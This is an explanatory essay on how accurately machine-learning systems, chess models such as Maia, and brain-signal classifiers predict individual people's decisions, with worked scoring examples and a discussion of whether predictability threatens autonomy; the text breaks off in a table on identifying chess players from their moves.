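# How well AI systems can predict individual human decisions, and the risks to autonomy

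## What it means to predict one person's decision

Individual prediction means forecasting what one particular person will choose, rather than what most people would choose in that person's place. Friends, spouses and card opponents have always done this informally. Machine-learning systems, which are programs that learn patterns from examples, now do it using records of what a person has said or done, ranging from a string of key presses to a two-hour interview. The choice may be a move in a game, a survey answer, a court ruling, a purchase or a medical treatment. Psychologists and economists want such forecasts because a theory of how people decide should produce them. Companies want them for advertising, pricing and software that acts on a customer's behalf. These forecasts also raise the question of whether people lose any autonomy, the capacity to govern their choices by reasons and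 values they accept as their own, when a machine can predict what they will do.

*Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) describes the usual set-up, in which a predictor is a function that takes a description of the options and outputs a probability for each. Researchers adjust the function until it fits a set of past choices, then measure its error on choices not used in the fitting, because a function that had merely memorised the past choices would predict them perfectly. The function has no information about any particular person, so if 70% of people take the safer of two gambles, its ideal output for that gamble is 0.7 for everyone. Predicting one person's decision also requires information about that person, and much of the difficulty is in getting that information to improve the predictions.

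### Groups and their members

Suppose that 70 people out of 100 would answer yes to some question. A program that assigns 70 yeses and 30 noes at random gets the total exactly right, but it will be right about only 58 of the people on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58), fewer than the 70 it would get by guessing yes every time. Errors about individuals cancel out in a total, so an accurate total is weak evidence that the individual predictions are accurate.

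Most early work with language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, tried to reproduce group-level results. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) recounts that the researchers who coined the term "silicon samples" for simulated survey respondents checked whether the answers had the right overall distribution, but not whether any one of them matched a real person. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 studies that applied such simulations and found that 35 still tested only average answers. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers across several questions. In the group games studied in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), a language model likewise reproduced how much a network of players cooperates, but not the range of strategies the players follow. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*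 (2026) points out that models can pick up links that hold on average, such as between political identity and opinion, and still be far off about particular respondents.

Ahn and colleagues make the distinction exact by splitting every answer into two parts, the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. Someone may like jazz more than most people do and cilantro less, and knowing the average popularity of each will not reveal this. The researchers also test predictions by shuffling them among the people who answered each question. Shuffling preserves the average and the spread, so a score that barely changes was not measuring anything individual. In one set of simulated respondents, the predictions explained only 4.4% of the deviations before the shuffle and almost none after it.

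### How to score a forecast

The simplest measure of accuracy is the share of predictions that exactly match people's choices. It suits choices between two options but has problems on longer scales. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) describes two of them for ratings of messages on a five-point scale. Most people had picked one of the two most favourable ratings, so a model could score well without telling people apart, and the measure ignores whether a wrong guess was too high or too low. It also counts a miss by one step as heavily as a miss by four.

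Measuring the average distance between the predicted and real answers fixes that last fault. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) divides this distance by the length of the scale and subtracts the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model predicts 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. The score is easy to misread as the percentage of answers predicted correctly. In the paper's data, answers drawn at random scored 0.629, so the simulated respondents' score of 0.748 is much less impressive than getting three quarters of the answers right.

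Correlation across people measures whether the people with higher predictions give higher answers. Peng and colleagues use a small example to show that two models can be equally far from people's answers but differ in whether they get this order right. Two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both is off by one point each time. A model that predicts 3 and 5 is also off by one point each time, but it puts the two people in the right order. The second model is much better for deciding which of two customers to telephone, but no better for answering a question in a customer's place.

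Researchers also compute correlations across the questions that one person answered, which can be misleading. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) distinguishes these within-person correlations, which reflect the pattern of a person's answers, from correlations that reflect differences between people. A within-person correlation can be high even for a model with no information about the person, because almost everybody rates certain things high and others low.

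The remaining kind of score uses the probability that the forecaster gave to the person's actual choice. One version, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 90% yes scores 0.01 if the person says yes and 0.81 if the person says no. Forecasting 70% for all 100 people in the example above gives an average score of 0.21, and a useful model has to score lower than that. Another version takes the negative logarithm of the probability, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Under either version, a forecaster does best by stating the odds honestly, whereas a count of exact matches treats a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast alike. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) uses exact matches, distance,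 correlation and Brier scores side by side, and it would help if more studies did the same.

### Baseline and retest agreement

A prediction score means little without a baseline and a rough estimate of how well anyone could do. The baseline is the score that a forecaster reaches without knowing anything about the person. Researchers usually estimate the upper limit by asking people the same questions again days or weeks later and measuring retest agreement, the share of answers that stay the same. Park and colleagues found that people repeated 79.5% of their answers to a large American social survey after two weeks, while always naming the most common answer scored 59.3%. On the 17 tasks in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public data set on about 2,000 Americans, average retest agreement was 81.72%.

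In the earlier example, 70 of 100 people say yes, so guessing yes every time scores 70%. If a model scores 78% and people agree with their own earlier answer 85% of the time, many papers would report a normalised accuracy of 92%, which is the model's accuracy divided by retest agreement (78/85). That looks nearly perfect, but always guessing yes would score 82% on the same measure. The model covers 8 of the 15 points between that baseline and retest agreement, or 53%.

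| Forecaster | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 70% | 82% | 0% |
| The model | 78% | 92% | 53% |
| The person's own earlier answer | 85% | 100% | 100% |

Economists have a name for the right-hand column. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) defines a theory's completeness as its improvement over a naive rule, divided by the largest improvement that the available information allows. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) writes it as

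completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − smallest possible error)

With errors of 30, 22 and 15 in 100, that gives 8/15 again. The two ways of reporting measure different things, and normalised accuracy is not wrong. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a value of 1 means the model matches a person as well as the person matches themselves two weeks later. But normalised accuracy misleads readers who take it for raw agreement. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) warns that the 85% often quoted for simulations of interviewed people is a normalised figure.

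A forecaster can also be more accurate than retest agreement, because an earlier answer is a noisy guide to a later one. If each person in the example leans one way and gives that answer 92% of the time, independently on each occasion, two answers will agree in about 85% of cases (0.92² + 0.08²). A forecaster who knew every person's leaning would be right 92% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 108%. Measured against a 92% ceiling, the model in the table has closed 36% of the gap. Real changes of mind also lower retest agreement, which is why *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) treats the human figure as a lower bound on how reliable people are. That paper draws on one survey that people repeated after ten days and another that they repeated after two years, so the two should not be expected to give comparable ceilings. People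 who remember their first answer and repeat it raise retest agreement.

### Better than whom?

A predictor is superhuman only by comparison with some human, and the candidates differ a lot in how hard they are to beat.

Strangers can predict a person's decision better than one might think. Rogers and colleagues had telephone callers rate how likely people were to keep their word about voting. Among people who said they would vote, those the callers rated certain to vote were twice as likely to turn out as those they rated unlikely to, according to the abstract reproduced in MindBlog's *Predicting whether you are going to vote* (2016). The callers were picking up non-verbal signs of doubt and deception.

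Most people would compare an AI's predictions with those of friends and family. The best-known comparison, by Wu Youyou and colleagues, used 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a personality questionnaire. Computer predictions from their Facebook Likes correlated 0.56 with the questionnaire results, against 0.49 for their Facebook friends' judgments (MindBlog, 2015). Given enough Likes, only a spouse rivalled the computer, according to the University of Cambridge. But the study predicted broad traits, and knowing that a brother is conscientious is not the same as knowing whether he will take a job. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) looked at behaviour instead, in 6,150 betting markets where people asked about their own futures ("Will I ...?"). Observers who had interacted with the person before picked the winning side no more often than strangers did. But having interacted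 with someone is far from knowing them as a spouse does, and *Identity from the Outside* notes that the best-known simulations of real people have not been compared with judges who know the person intimately. It remains largely unknown whether AI can predict actual decisions better than close family can.

A system's predictions can also be compared with the person's own forecast, which for voting is close to the easiest benchmark to beat. *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (Rogers and Aida, 2013) matched 29,403 interviews with public records of who voted. In the 2008 presidential election, people's forecasts explained 4.0% of the variation in turnout, while their past voting explained 10.8%, so by this benchmark a predictor using only past votes was already superhuman. More than half of those who said they would not vote did vote, so predicting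 the opposite would have been more accurate for that group. People had not simply forgotten their habits, since in a Wisconsin election, asking them to recall their last comparable vote before making a forecast left its accuracy at 80%.

The person has one advantage, which grows as the decision approaches. In the markets that Chen and colleagues studied, the person's own trades accounted for 38% of the price movement towards the eventual outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of markets about outside events, and the correction came late. Anyone who claims to have beaten a person's self-forecast should therefore state when the person made it, since a forecast made a month before an election is easier to beat than one made at the polling station.

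### Does deliberation defeat prediction?

Deliberation means weighing the reasons for and against the options before choosing. The common belief that it makes a choice impossible to predict combines several claims that need different evidence.

Thinking longer could make a person's choice harder or easier to predict, and which it does is an empirical question. Reflection may bring in considerations that no record contains. It may also reduce the influence of mood and accident and bring the choice into line with values the person has held for years, in which case anyone who knows those values will predict the considered choice better than a hasty one. Peng and colleagues found that simulated people choose more like textbook rational agents than the real people they are based on. This is weak evidence that reflection makes choices easier to predict, since it suggests that models fail to capture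 some of people's lapses and shortcuts. A proper test would compare prediction accuracy on quick and slow choices by the same people, allowing for the fact that people think longest about the hardest choices.

Another claim is that a person who knows the prediction can defy it. If f(x) is what someone does after hearing the forecast x, an announced forecast comes true only if f(x) = x. For a contrarian with two options, f(yes) = no and f(no) = yes, so any announced forecast will be wrong. A forecast in a sealed envelope can still be right every time, because the contrarian's reaction is predictable. Defiance therefore limits what a predictor can correctly announce, but not what it can know. An online essay, *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, argues that even a formal proof of what someone will do fails if that person decides to ignore it. One commenter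 replied that a clever enough predictor would search for a forecast the person would go along with, meaning an x for which f(x) = x. Such an x probably exists for most people, since few are complete contrarians. In the experiments of *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants who heard a machine's forecast drifted towards fulfilling it.

The last claim is that people cannot predict their own choice while they are still making it, because, according to the essay, deciding is how they find out what they will do. That may be true, but an observer can still know what someone will choose before that person has decided. The claim may also help explain why people see their own futures as so open. In one of the replications in *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?*, people rated their own future decisions as less predictable than those of someone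 close to them (2.93 against 3.38 on average). For past decisions, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

### Is being predictable a loss of autonomy?

There is an old argument that being predictable does not make a person less free. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined an honest and wealthy friend visiting his house. He was as sure that the friend would not stab him to steal his silver inkstand as he was that the house, which was new and solid, would not fall down. Nobody thinks this makes the friend less free, since his own honesty is what makes him predictable.

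John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* (1843) that anyone who thoroughly knew a person's character and circumstances would not hesitate to predict what that person would do, and that we do not feel less free because those who know us well can do so. Philosophers call this position compatibilism, the view that a choice can be free even though it has causes. In a passage quoted in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998), Mill adds that people are morally free when their habits and temptations do not control them, and so only someone "of confirmed virtue is completely free". On this view, the freest people are among the easiest to predict, at least in moral decisions. An addict may be just as predictable. The difference is whether the predictable behavior comes from something the person endorses, which a forecaster's accuracy does not show.

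The argument's weak spot is its use of a friend as the predictor. Hume's foresight was harmless partly because he wasn't trying to manipulate his guest. Commenters on the online essay object that someone determines a person's choice if they can predict how it depends on what the person sees, work out what sight would produce the choice they want, and arrange for the person to see it. One commenter compares this to boiling a kettle, where the cook controls the outcome without following what each part of the water is doing. The essay's author replies that a person under such overpowering influence is no longer present as the one deciding. This reply seems to concede the danger and only describe it differently.

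The commenters are right that such a person has lost something, and I think most compatibilists would agree. But prediction is only one of the commenters' premises. Knowing that a woman will buy coffee tomorrow doesn't let anyone influence her. Someone who knows what she would do at each of ten prices, and who also sets the price, can influence her choice. Most accuracy figures measure how well a model predicts a choice in the situation as it stands, so they are a poor guide to how well anyone could steer that choice. Whether such steering counts as manipulation is also disputed. Prediction can also give someone power without any influence over what a person sees, as when an opponent guesses the next move and only has to prepare for it.

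## Games in which people try not to be predicted

In some games, players try to be unpredictable because an opponent who can guess their next move has an advantage. In the simplest such game, a player presses "f" or "d" in as random an order as possible, and a program tries to guess each press in advance. A program with no information about the player would be right half the time. In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that a program of this kind he wrote for a class at Berkeley was right about 70% of the time.

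The method is very crude. A programmer who goes by the name elsehow (2016), in *aaronson-oracle*, published a version that anyone can play and quoted Aaronson's recollection of how the original worked:

1. Store every key the person has pressed.
2. For each of the 32 possible runs of five keys, count how often "f" came next and how often "d" did.
3. Look up the five most recent keys and guess whichever key has followed that run more often.
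4. Add the person's actual press to the counts and repeat.

With runs of two keys instead of five, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose someone has typed f d f f d f d d f d. The counts are then:

| Run | Followed by f | Followed by d |
|---|---|---|
| f f | 0 | 1 |
| f d | 2 | 1 |
| d f | 1 | 2 |
| d d | 1 | 0 |

The last two keys are "f d". That pair has been followed by "f" twice and by "d" once, so the program guesses "f". If the player presses "f", the last two keys become "d f", which "d" has followed more often, so the program guesses "d". If a player has slipped into alternating between the two keys, the program will guess each key correctly.

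Predicting from five-key runs takes more data than predicting from shorter ones, because a hundred presses give only 95 counts to spread over 32 possible runs, about three each. Aaronson suggested using shorter runs early in the game, or starting with the counts from earlier players in the hope that the new player would be similar. The online version does neither. To show that that version was not cheating, elsehow tested it on keys from a pseudo-random number generator, whose output has no pattern that such a program could use.

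Aaronson recalls that the program predicted the people he challenged 70% to 80% of the time, and that he could not beat it himself even though he knew how it worked. It was right exactly 50% of the time for one student, who explained that he "just used his free will". This is a classroom story, and Aaronson does not give the number of students or key presses. Both matter, because if a student were really 55% predictable, the program would still guess 50 or fewer of 100 presses correctly nearly one time in five.

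*LT^2C^2* (2013), named after the small programming language behind its predictor, reports a more controlled experiment. Its 38 participants had programming experience and knew the theory of randomness. They pressed left and right arrows in four blocks of 120, and after each block they learned how often the predictor had been right. The analysis excluded 14 of the 152 sequences because they were so predictable, so knowing the theory of randomness does not guarantee that a person can produce a random sequence.

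Attempts to build machines that predict players' choices go back to the early 1950s, when David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built one that played matching pennies. In this game, one player tries to match the other's choice of heads or tails. The machine tracked whether people repeated or changed their choice after winning and losing, and it won slightly more than half of almost 10,000 games. His colleague Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler machine that made a prediction only when the player had reacted in the same way the last two times a situation came up, and otherwise played at random. Shannon's machine beat Hagelbarger's when the two played each other.

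### Rock-paper-scissors

Most of the recent experiments use rock-paper-scissors, where a random guess is right a third of the time. In *Neural decoding of competitive decision-making in Rock–Paper–Scissors* (Moerel, Grootswagers and colleagues, 2025), 31 pairs of people played 480 games each. Rock was the favourite move of 52% of the players, and scissors was the favourite of 15%. A Markov chain, a model that estimates the next move from the ones just before it, predicted most players' moves better than chance. The players apparently could not predict their opponents' moves this well. The researchers recorded the players' brain activity and found no trace of the opponent's next move until it appeared on the screen.

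In other experiments the opponent is a program that learns during the game. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (Arai, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) used a small neural network that predicted the next move from the last two moves on each side. *Characterizing human random-sequence generation* (Wong, Merholz and Maoz, 2021) used a program that looked for patterns in both the player's moves and their wins and losses. The program in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) combined several Markov chains of different memory lengths and in each round followed the one that had done best recently.

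| Experiment | Players | Rounds each | Average net loss per 100 rounds | Program's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arai and colleagues | 298 | 300 | 5 | 37% |
| Wong and colleagues | 99 | 200 | 11 | 41% |
| Wang and colleagues | 52 | 300 | 12 | 42% |

The last column estimates prediction accuracy, p, from the scores. A program wins whenever its guess is right. If its wrong guesses lead to draws and losses equally often, its average gain per round is p − (1 − p)/2, and solving for p gives the percentages shown.

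These accuracies are surprisingly low for programs that almost always win. Wang and colleagues report that their program beat more than 95% of its opponents, but that figure doesn't measure how many moves it predicted. An accuracy of 42% is enough to win most 300-round matches because it gives the program an expected lead of about 37 points, while luck typically shifts the score by about 14. Some people are far more predictable. The program won 198 of 300 rounds against one player, so it guessed that person's move correctly about 66% of the time.

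A short choice history, meaning the record of someone's earlier choices in the same task, seems to be enough for a program to beat people in Wang and colleagues' experiment. For 11 of the players, they list what each Markov chain would have scored on the moves that person made. A chain that always looked at the last four moves would have beaten all 11, by an average of 48 points, compared with 36 for the combined program. Those players might have moved differently against a different opponent, but the result weakens Wang and colleagues' argument that a program needs to switch between models because people's patterns differ so much.

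Telling people to be random made little difference to whether they beat the computer. Wong and colleagues told 48 players that the computer was looking for patterns in their choices and that they had to be as random as possible to win. Four of them beat it, compared with three of the 51 players who heard nothing about its strategy.

Yet the same players passed a test of randomness. The researchers measured how far a standard compression method could shorten each sequence of moves, since patterns make a sequence easier to compress. The players' average scores during the game fell within the range for sequences from a computer's pseudo-random generator. The two results are compatible because a player whose next move can be guessed 41% of the time still produces about 99% as much information per move as a random choice among three equally likely moves. A compression test on some 200 moves can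 easily miss such a small departure from randomness, but an opponent who exploits it round after round will usually win overall. The test was also lenient because it compared the average of a whole group with the spread of single random sequences.

Some evidence suggests that people can play nearly at random. In one experiment in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, players facing an opponent with no exploitable pattern played almost randomly as a group, apart from a slight preference for rock. But the researchers checked only for favourite moves and habits such as repeating a winning move. Arai and colleagues also found averages close to one third, but they argue that these averages hide short-lived rules. Someone who repeats winning moves for twenty rounds and then avoids repeating them for forty will look random over the whole game, but a program that keeps updating can exploit each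 phase while it lasts.

### Why people are bad at being random

People asked to produce a random sequence switch between options too often, a tendency psychologists call alternation bias. A fair coin tossed 100 times will usually produce at least one run of six identical results, but few people inventing a sequence would include one. If someone switches keys 60% of the time, a program that always guesses the key they didn't just press is already right 60% of the time.

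One explanation is that people treat chance as if it had to even out quickly. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* tests two models of this kind on 21,975 sequences of made-up coin flips from 167 people. The researchers offered to pay them only if a computer could not confidently identify the flips as human. In one model, people behave as if they were drawing balls from an urn without putting them back. If the urn starts with five balls marked heads and five marked tails, the chance of tails is 5/9 (56%) after one head and 5/8 (63%) after two, whereas with a real coin it stays at 50%.

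People's tendency to alternate explains only part of the pattern in the sequences they try to make random. Wong and colleagues found that the average length of people's runs explained at most 29% of the differences in how random their sequences were. *Heterogeneous Suppression of Sequential Effects in Random Sequence Generation* notes that a model using only the previous choice cannot reproduce the longer patterns in people's sequences. Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, trace the patterns to the way the mind draws examples from memory, moving from each one to something nearby and tending to continue in the same direction. They found the same flaws when people generated random items from a distribution they had only just learned, and so had had little time to form habits about. This counts against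 the older view that people try to suppress their habits and don't quite manage it.

Producing random sequences also takes effort. It draws on working memory, and damage to the frontal lobes makes people worse at it. But *Indicators of the human origin of numbers* (2024), a review of ten flaws in the sequences people produce, reports that patients with aphasia, a speech disorder caused by brain damage, were less prone than healthy people to cycling through the options.

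The flaws in people's attempts at randomness differ enough to identify who produced a sequence. Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021), in *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*, collected digits that 115 people had tried to make random. Given one pair of 300-digit sequences by the same person and one pair by different people, their method would rate the first pair as more similar 96.5% of the time. Each person's patterns were stable over a week. *Analysing Humanly Generated Random Number Sequences* used a person's patterns to predict their next digit from 1 to 9 and was right 45% of the time in the best case, against 11% by chance. This prediction depends on knowing the individual, since a program that knew only the average person's habits would miss much of the pattern.

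### What beats the program

If a player flips a coin to choose each key press, the program's accuracy will be 50% in the long run, however much data it has. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability is the only strategy that no opponent can exploit, but it cannot exploit an opponent either. A player without a coin can use a fact the program doesn't have. In discussing an imaginary perfect predictor, Aaronson points out that someone could base a decision on the number of letters in their first-grade teacher's name, though one name determines only one key press.

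A player can do better than 50% by working out the program's guess and doing the opposite. In the example above, the program guesses "f", so the player presses "d". Someone who kept this up would make the program wrong on every press where the counts were not tied. Keeping track of the counts is hard because the real program has 64 of them and they change during the game, which is probably why Aaronson lost to his own code. A player with a second copy of the program could do it easily. The players in Arai and colleagues' experiment seem to have managed a rough version without one, since their results improved sharply just after they switched rules, when the program's model of them was out of date. The method for detecting these switches gave many false alarms, so the exact timing is uncertain.

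Neither flipping a coin nor working out the program's guess is strong evidence that deliberation defeats prediction. Flipping a coin avoids deliberation, because after deciding to flip it the player has nothing left to weigh. Working out the program's guess does involve reasoning about which key to press, but it succeeds because the player knows how the program works. Thinking just as hard without that knowledge may not help. Wong and colleagues gave players half a second to respond after a signal, while Wang and colleagues allowed up to 40 seconds, and the players with more time lost by about as much. This comparison is loose because the programs and players were different. A more basic problem is that players have no reason to prefer "f" to "d", so the game can't show much about decisions that depend on reasons.

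### Predicting a button press from brain activity

The same problem affects the best-known attempts to predict choices from the brain. Soon and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, put people in a scanner that measures blood flow and asked them to press a left or right button whenever they felt like it. To time each decision, people reported which letter in a changing stream on a screen was showing when they made up their minds. A classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into categories) used patterns of brain activity to predict which button they would press, and it was right about 60% of the time, against 50% by chance. The patterns appeared up to seven seconds before the reported decision, or about ten seconds before it when adjusted for the delay in blood flow.

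Predicting a choice ten seconds ahead is striking, but 60% accuracy is only slightly better than chance, and Aaronson's program did better without brain data. Aaronson says he would be persuaded that he lacked free will if, after making a choice, he were shown a card that had correctly predicted it, but at 60% accuracy, two in five such cards would be wrong.

Members of the same research group found similar early signals in 2011 with a stronger scanner, and in 2013 for choices between adding and subtracting numbers, again with modest accuracy. The main dispute is about what the classifiers detect. Lages and Jaworska (2012) trained classifiers only on people's previous responses in tasks of this kind, and these did about as well as classifiers trained on brain data. If people alternate more often than chance, brain activity left over from the last choice will help to predict the next one,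 even if that activity plays no part in producing it. Moerel and colleagues' recordings make this explanation more plausible, because players' brain signals still carried information about the previous move while they were deciding on the next one.

Brain activity recorded just before a move can also be used to predict it. *Predicting rock–paper–scissors choices based on single‐trial EEG signals* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) used scalp electrodes to record the last 1.5 seconds before each key press. The classifiers, trained on the first two thirds of a person's games and tested on the rest, were right 43% to 46% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. This is only slightly better than the estimated accuracy of the programs that used only past moves. It is also doubtful how much of this is prediction, because players had five seconds to think and a countdown before they pressed a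 key. Each move had its own key, so the classifiers may partly have detected a finger getting ready. Moerel and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the button for each move between blocks and asking for a response only after a two-second decision period, and they could still detect the player's own choice during that period.

People can sometimes cancel a movement after a computer has correctly detected that it is coming. In *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) had people compete with a computer that monitored their brain signals. People earned points by pressing a pedal while a light was green. The computer had learned to recognise the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity in roughly the last second before a spontaneous movement, and it turned the light red when it detected one. People could still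 cancel the movement if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement would have begun, but not if it turned red later.

So the signal allows a forecast only that someone will move unless something stops them. When the light turns red and the foot stays still, it is unclear whether the person cancelled a movement or the computer raised a false alarm. The computer also predicted only when people would move, not which movement they would make, because there was just one pedal to press.

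### Arbitrary and meaningful choices

Neuroscientists have often studied arbitrary choices because, as Wong and colleagues explain, many regard an action done for no reason as the purest example of a free one. This is an odd assumption if freedom has anything to do with acting on one's values. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz and colleagues (2019) tested whether the readiness potential also appears before choices that people have reasons to care about. Participants rated a set of charities, then chose between pairs of them by pressing one of two buttons. In the meaningful trials, the charity they chose could receive $1,000 while the other received nothing. In the arbitrary trials, both would receive $500 whichever button they pressed.

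The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices and was absent before the meaningful ones. Schurger and colleagues (2012) model the signal as random fluctuations in brain activity that tip someone into moving when they have no reason to move at one moment rather than another. This may explain the difference, because the fluctuations matter less when there are reasons. Maoz and colleagues' result seriously weakens the case for generalising from spontaneous button presses to decisions about marriage or work, although it comes from a small experiment on one kind of decision.

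The signal's absence does not show that meaningful choices are harder to predict. The signal would have shown only that a movement was coming, not which charity the person preferred. People's earlier ratings were a better guide to their preferences, and their choices matched those ratings much more often when the money depended on the choice than when it did not.

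## Chess moves predicted player by player

Chess players have reasons to prefer one move to another, unlike people pressing keys at random, so chess is a better test of whether programs can predict considered decisions. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) also gives practical reasons for using chess. Computers have outplayed every human since about 2005, so a program's weakness at chess need not limit how well it predicts people. Players range from beginners to world champions, and ratings measure their strength accurately. Websites record the position, move and thinking time for every decision, and people played more than a billion games online in 2019.

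*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) conservatively estimates that a player has 20 legal moves to choose from on average, so a random guess would rarely be right. Chess engines, programs that search possible continuations for the move most likely to win, provide a more demanding baseline. People also want to win, so the engine's choice is a sensible guess at theirs. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, picked the same move as the human 33% to 41% of the time in games from Lichess, a free chess site. Weakening Stockfish by limiting how many moves ahead it searched did not help it predict weak players, because its mistakes were not the ones people make.

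### From the best move to the human move

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia to predict the move a person would make, rather than the best move. It is a neural network based on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both networks take a position and output a probability for each possible move. Training AlphaZero raises the probability of moves that look strong after a search through future positions, while training Maia raises the probability of the move the person made, however bad. The researchers trained nine versions for ratings from 1100 to 1900 (the average on Lichess is about 1500), each on 12 million games between players of similar strength.

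Maia predicts a player's move by picking the most probable one, without looking ahead. Letting it look ahead lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, while including the last six moves on each side raised it by about 3. Five of the versions reached 50.8% to 52.9% accuracy on the players they predicted best. Accuracy dropped to 46% when the version for the strongest group was used to predict the weakest players.

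Later models changed the design but kept the same training target. Maia-2 (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. Allie, from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text as a sequence of words. Maia-3, the model in *Chessformer*, takes as input the 64 squares of the board in the current position and in the previous seven. Monroe and colleagues compare all of them on 884,049 positions from blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game.

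| Model | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Maia (2020) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie (2024) | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5 predicted moves better than the first two Maia models, even though OpenAI never intended it to play chess. Maia-2 looks better on the longer games it was designed for, where it led the best single version of Maia by almost two points.

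The test leaves out the first ten moves of each game (five by each player), because many people have memorised them, and all moves after a player's clock first drops below 30 seconds. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) reports that on blitz games from May 2026, including these moves lowered Maia-3's accuracy only from 57.5% to 57.0%. The paper's own model, which also uses the players' clocks, did slightly better, at 57.9% without these moves and 57.6% with them.

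It is hard to say how close 57% is to the best possible score. Tang and colleagues point out that a player will not always make the same move in the same position, so the ceiling is far below 100%. Checking how often players repeat their own moves would measure this, but positions rarely recur in ordinary games after the opening. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy levels off at around 50% for weaker players, while larger models improve it much more for strong players. Their explanation is that weak play is simple but erratic, whereas strong play is more consistent but takes a better model to predict.

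### Adapting a model to one player

All these models predict what players of a given strength would do. To predict individual players' moves, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, 2020) made a separate model for each player. They started each one from the version of Maia for 1900-rated players and continued its training on the player's games, a method called fine-tuning. They then compared each model with the general Maia closest to the player's rating.

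| Games available from the player | General model | Personal model | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

A personal model trained on 1,000 games did worse than the general one, probably because it learned chance patterns in those games instead of the player's lasting habits. Few people have played enough games to benefit from a personal model. Playing 5,000 games takes about 1,000 hours, and less than 1% of Lichess players have done it, according to *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025).

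Their alternative, Maia4All, needs far fewer games because it changes far less of the model. Maia-2 represents each of 11 rating groups by an embedding, a list of numbers that shifts the network's predictions. Maia4All gives each player an embedding instead, in two stages:

1. Choose prototype players of every strength who have played many games. Train an embedding for each of them, together with the network they all share, so that the network learns to respond to differences between individuals.
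2. For a new player, use a second network to find the prototypes whose moves look most similar, and start from a weighted average of their embeddings. Then adjust only the new player's embedding to fit that player's moves, leaving the shared network alone.

With 20 games from each player, Maia4All raised move-prediction accuracy from 51.5% to 53.2%, about the same gain as fine-tuning achieved with 5,000 games. Adjusting Maia-2 directly, without the prototypes, gave 51.9%. Increasing the number of games to 500 raised Maia4All's accuracy only to 53.7%.

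Knowing the individual therefore adds two to five points, which is modest compared with the benefit of modelling people in general. For players rated 1900, the first Maia beat Stockfish by about 12 points without using any games from the person it was predicting. Maia-3 gained 5.5 points over Maia, slightly more than fine-tuning on 40,000 of one person's games added. Some of that gain may come from information about the individual, because Monroe and colleagues suspect that recent positions help by revealing something about the player. It is also unclear how much a personal version of Maia-3 would add.

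Personal data help most in the opening. One score used by McIlroy-Young and colleagues penalises a model for giving a low probability to the move the player made. Personal models cut this penalty from 2.40 to 0.92 in the opening, but only from 2.15 to 1.95 in the rest of the game. People tend to repeat their favourite openings, so much of what a personal model learns is habit and preparation rather than how the person thinks about a new position.

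### Recognising players from their moves

Personal models predict moves only slightly better than general ones, but they are very good at identifying players. McIlroy-Young and colleagues took games by an unidentified player, ran the personal models of 400 players on them, and picked the player whose model predicted the most moves. A random guess would be right 0.25% of the time.

| Moves used | 10 games | 30 games | 100 games |
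|---|---|---|---|
| All moves | 86% | 94% | 98% |
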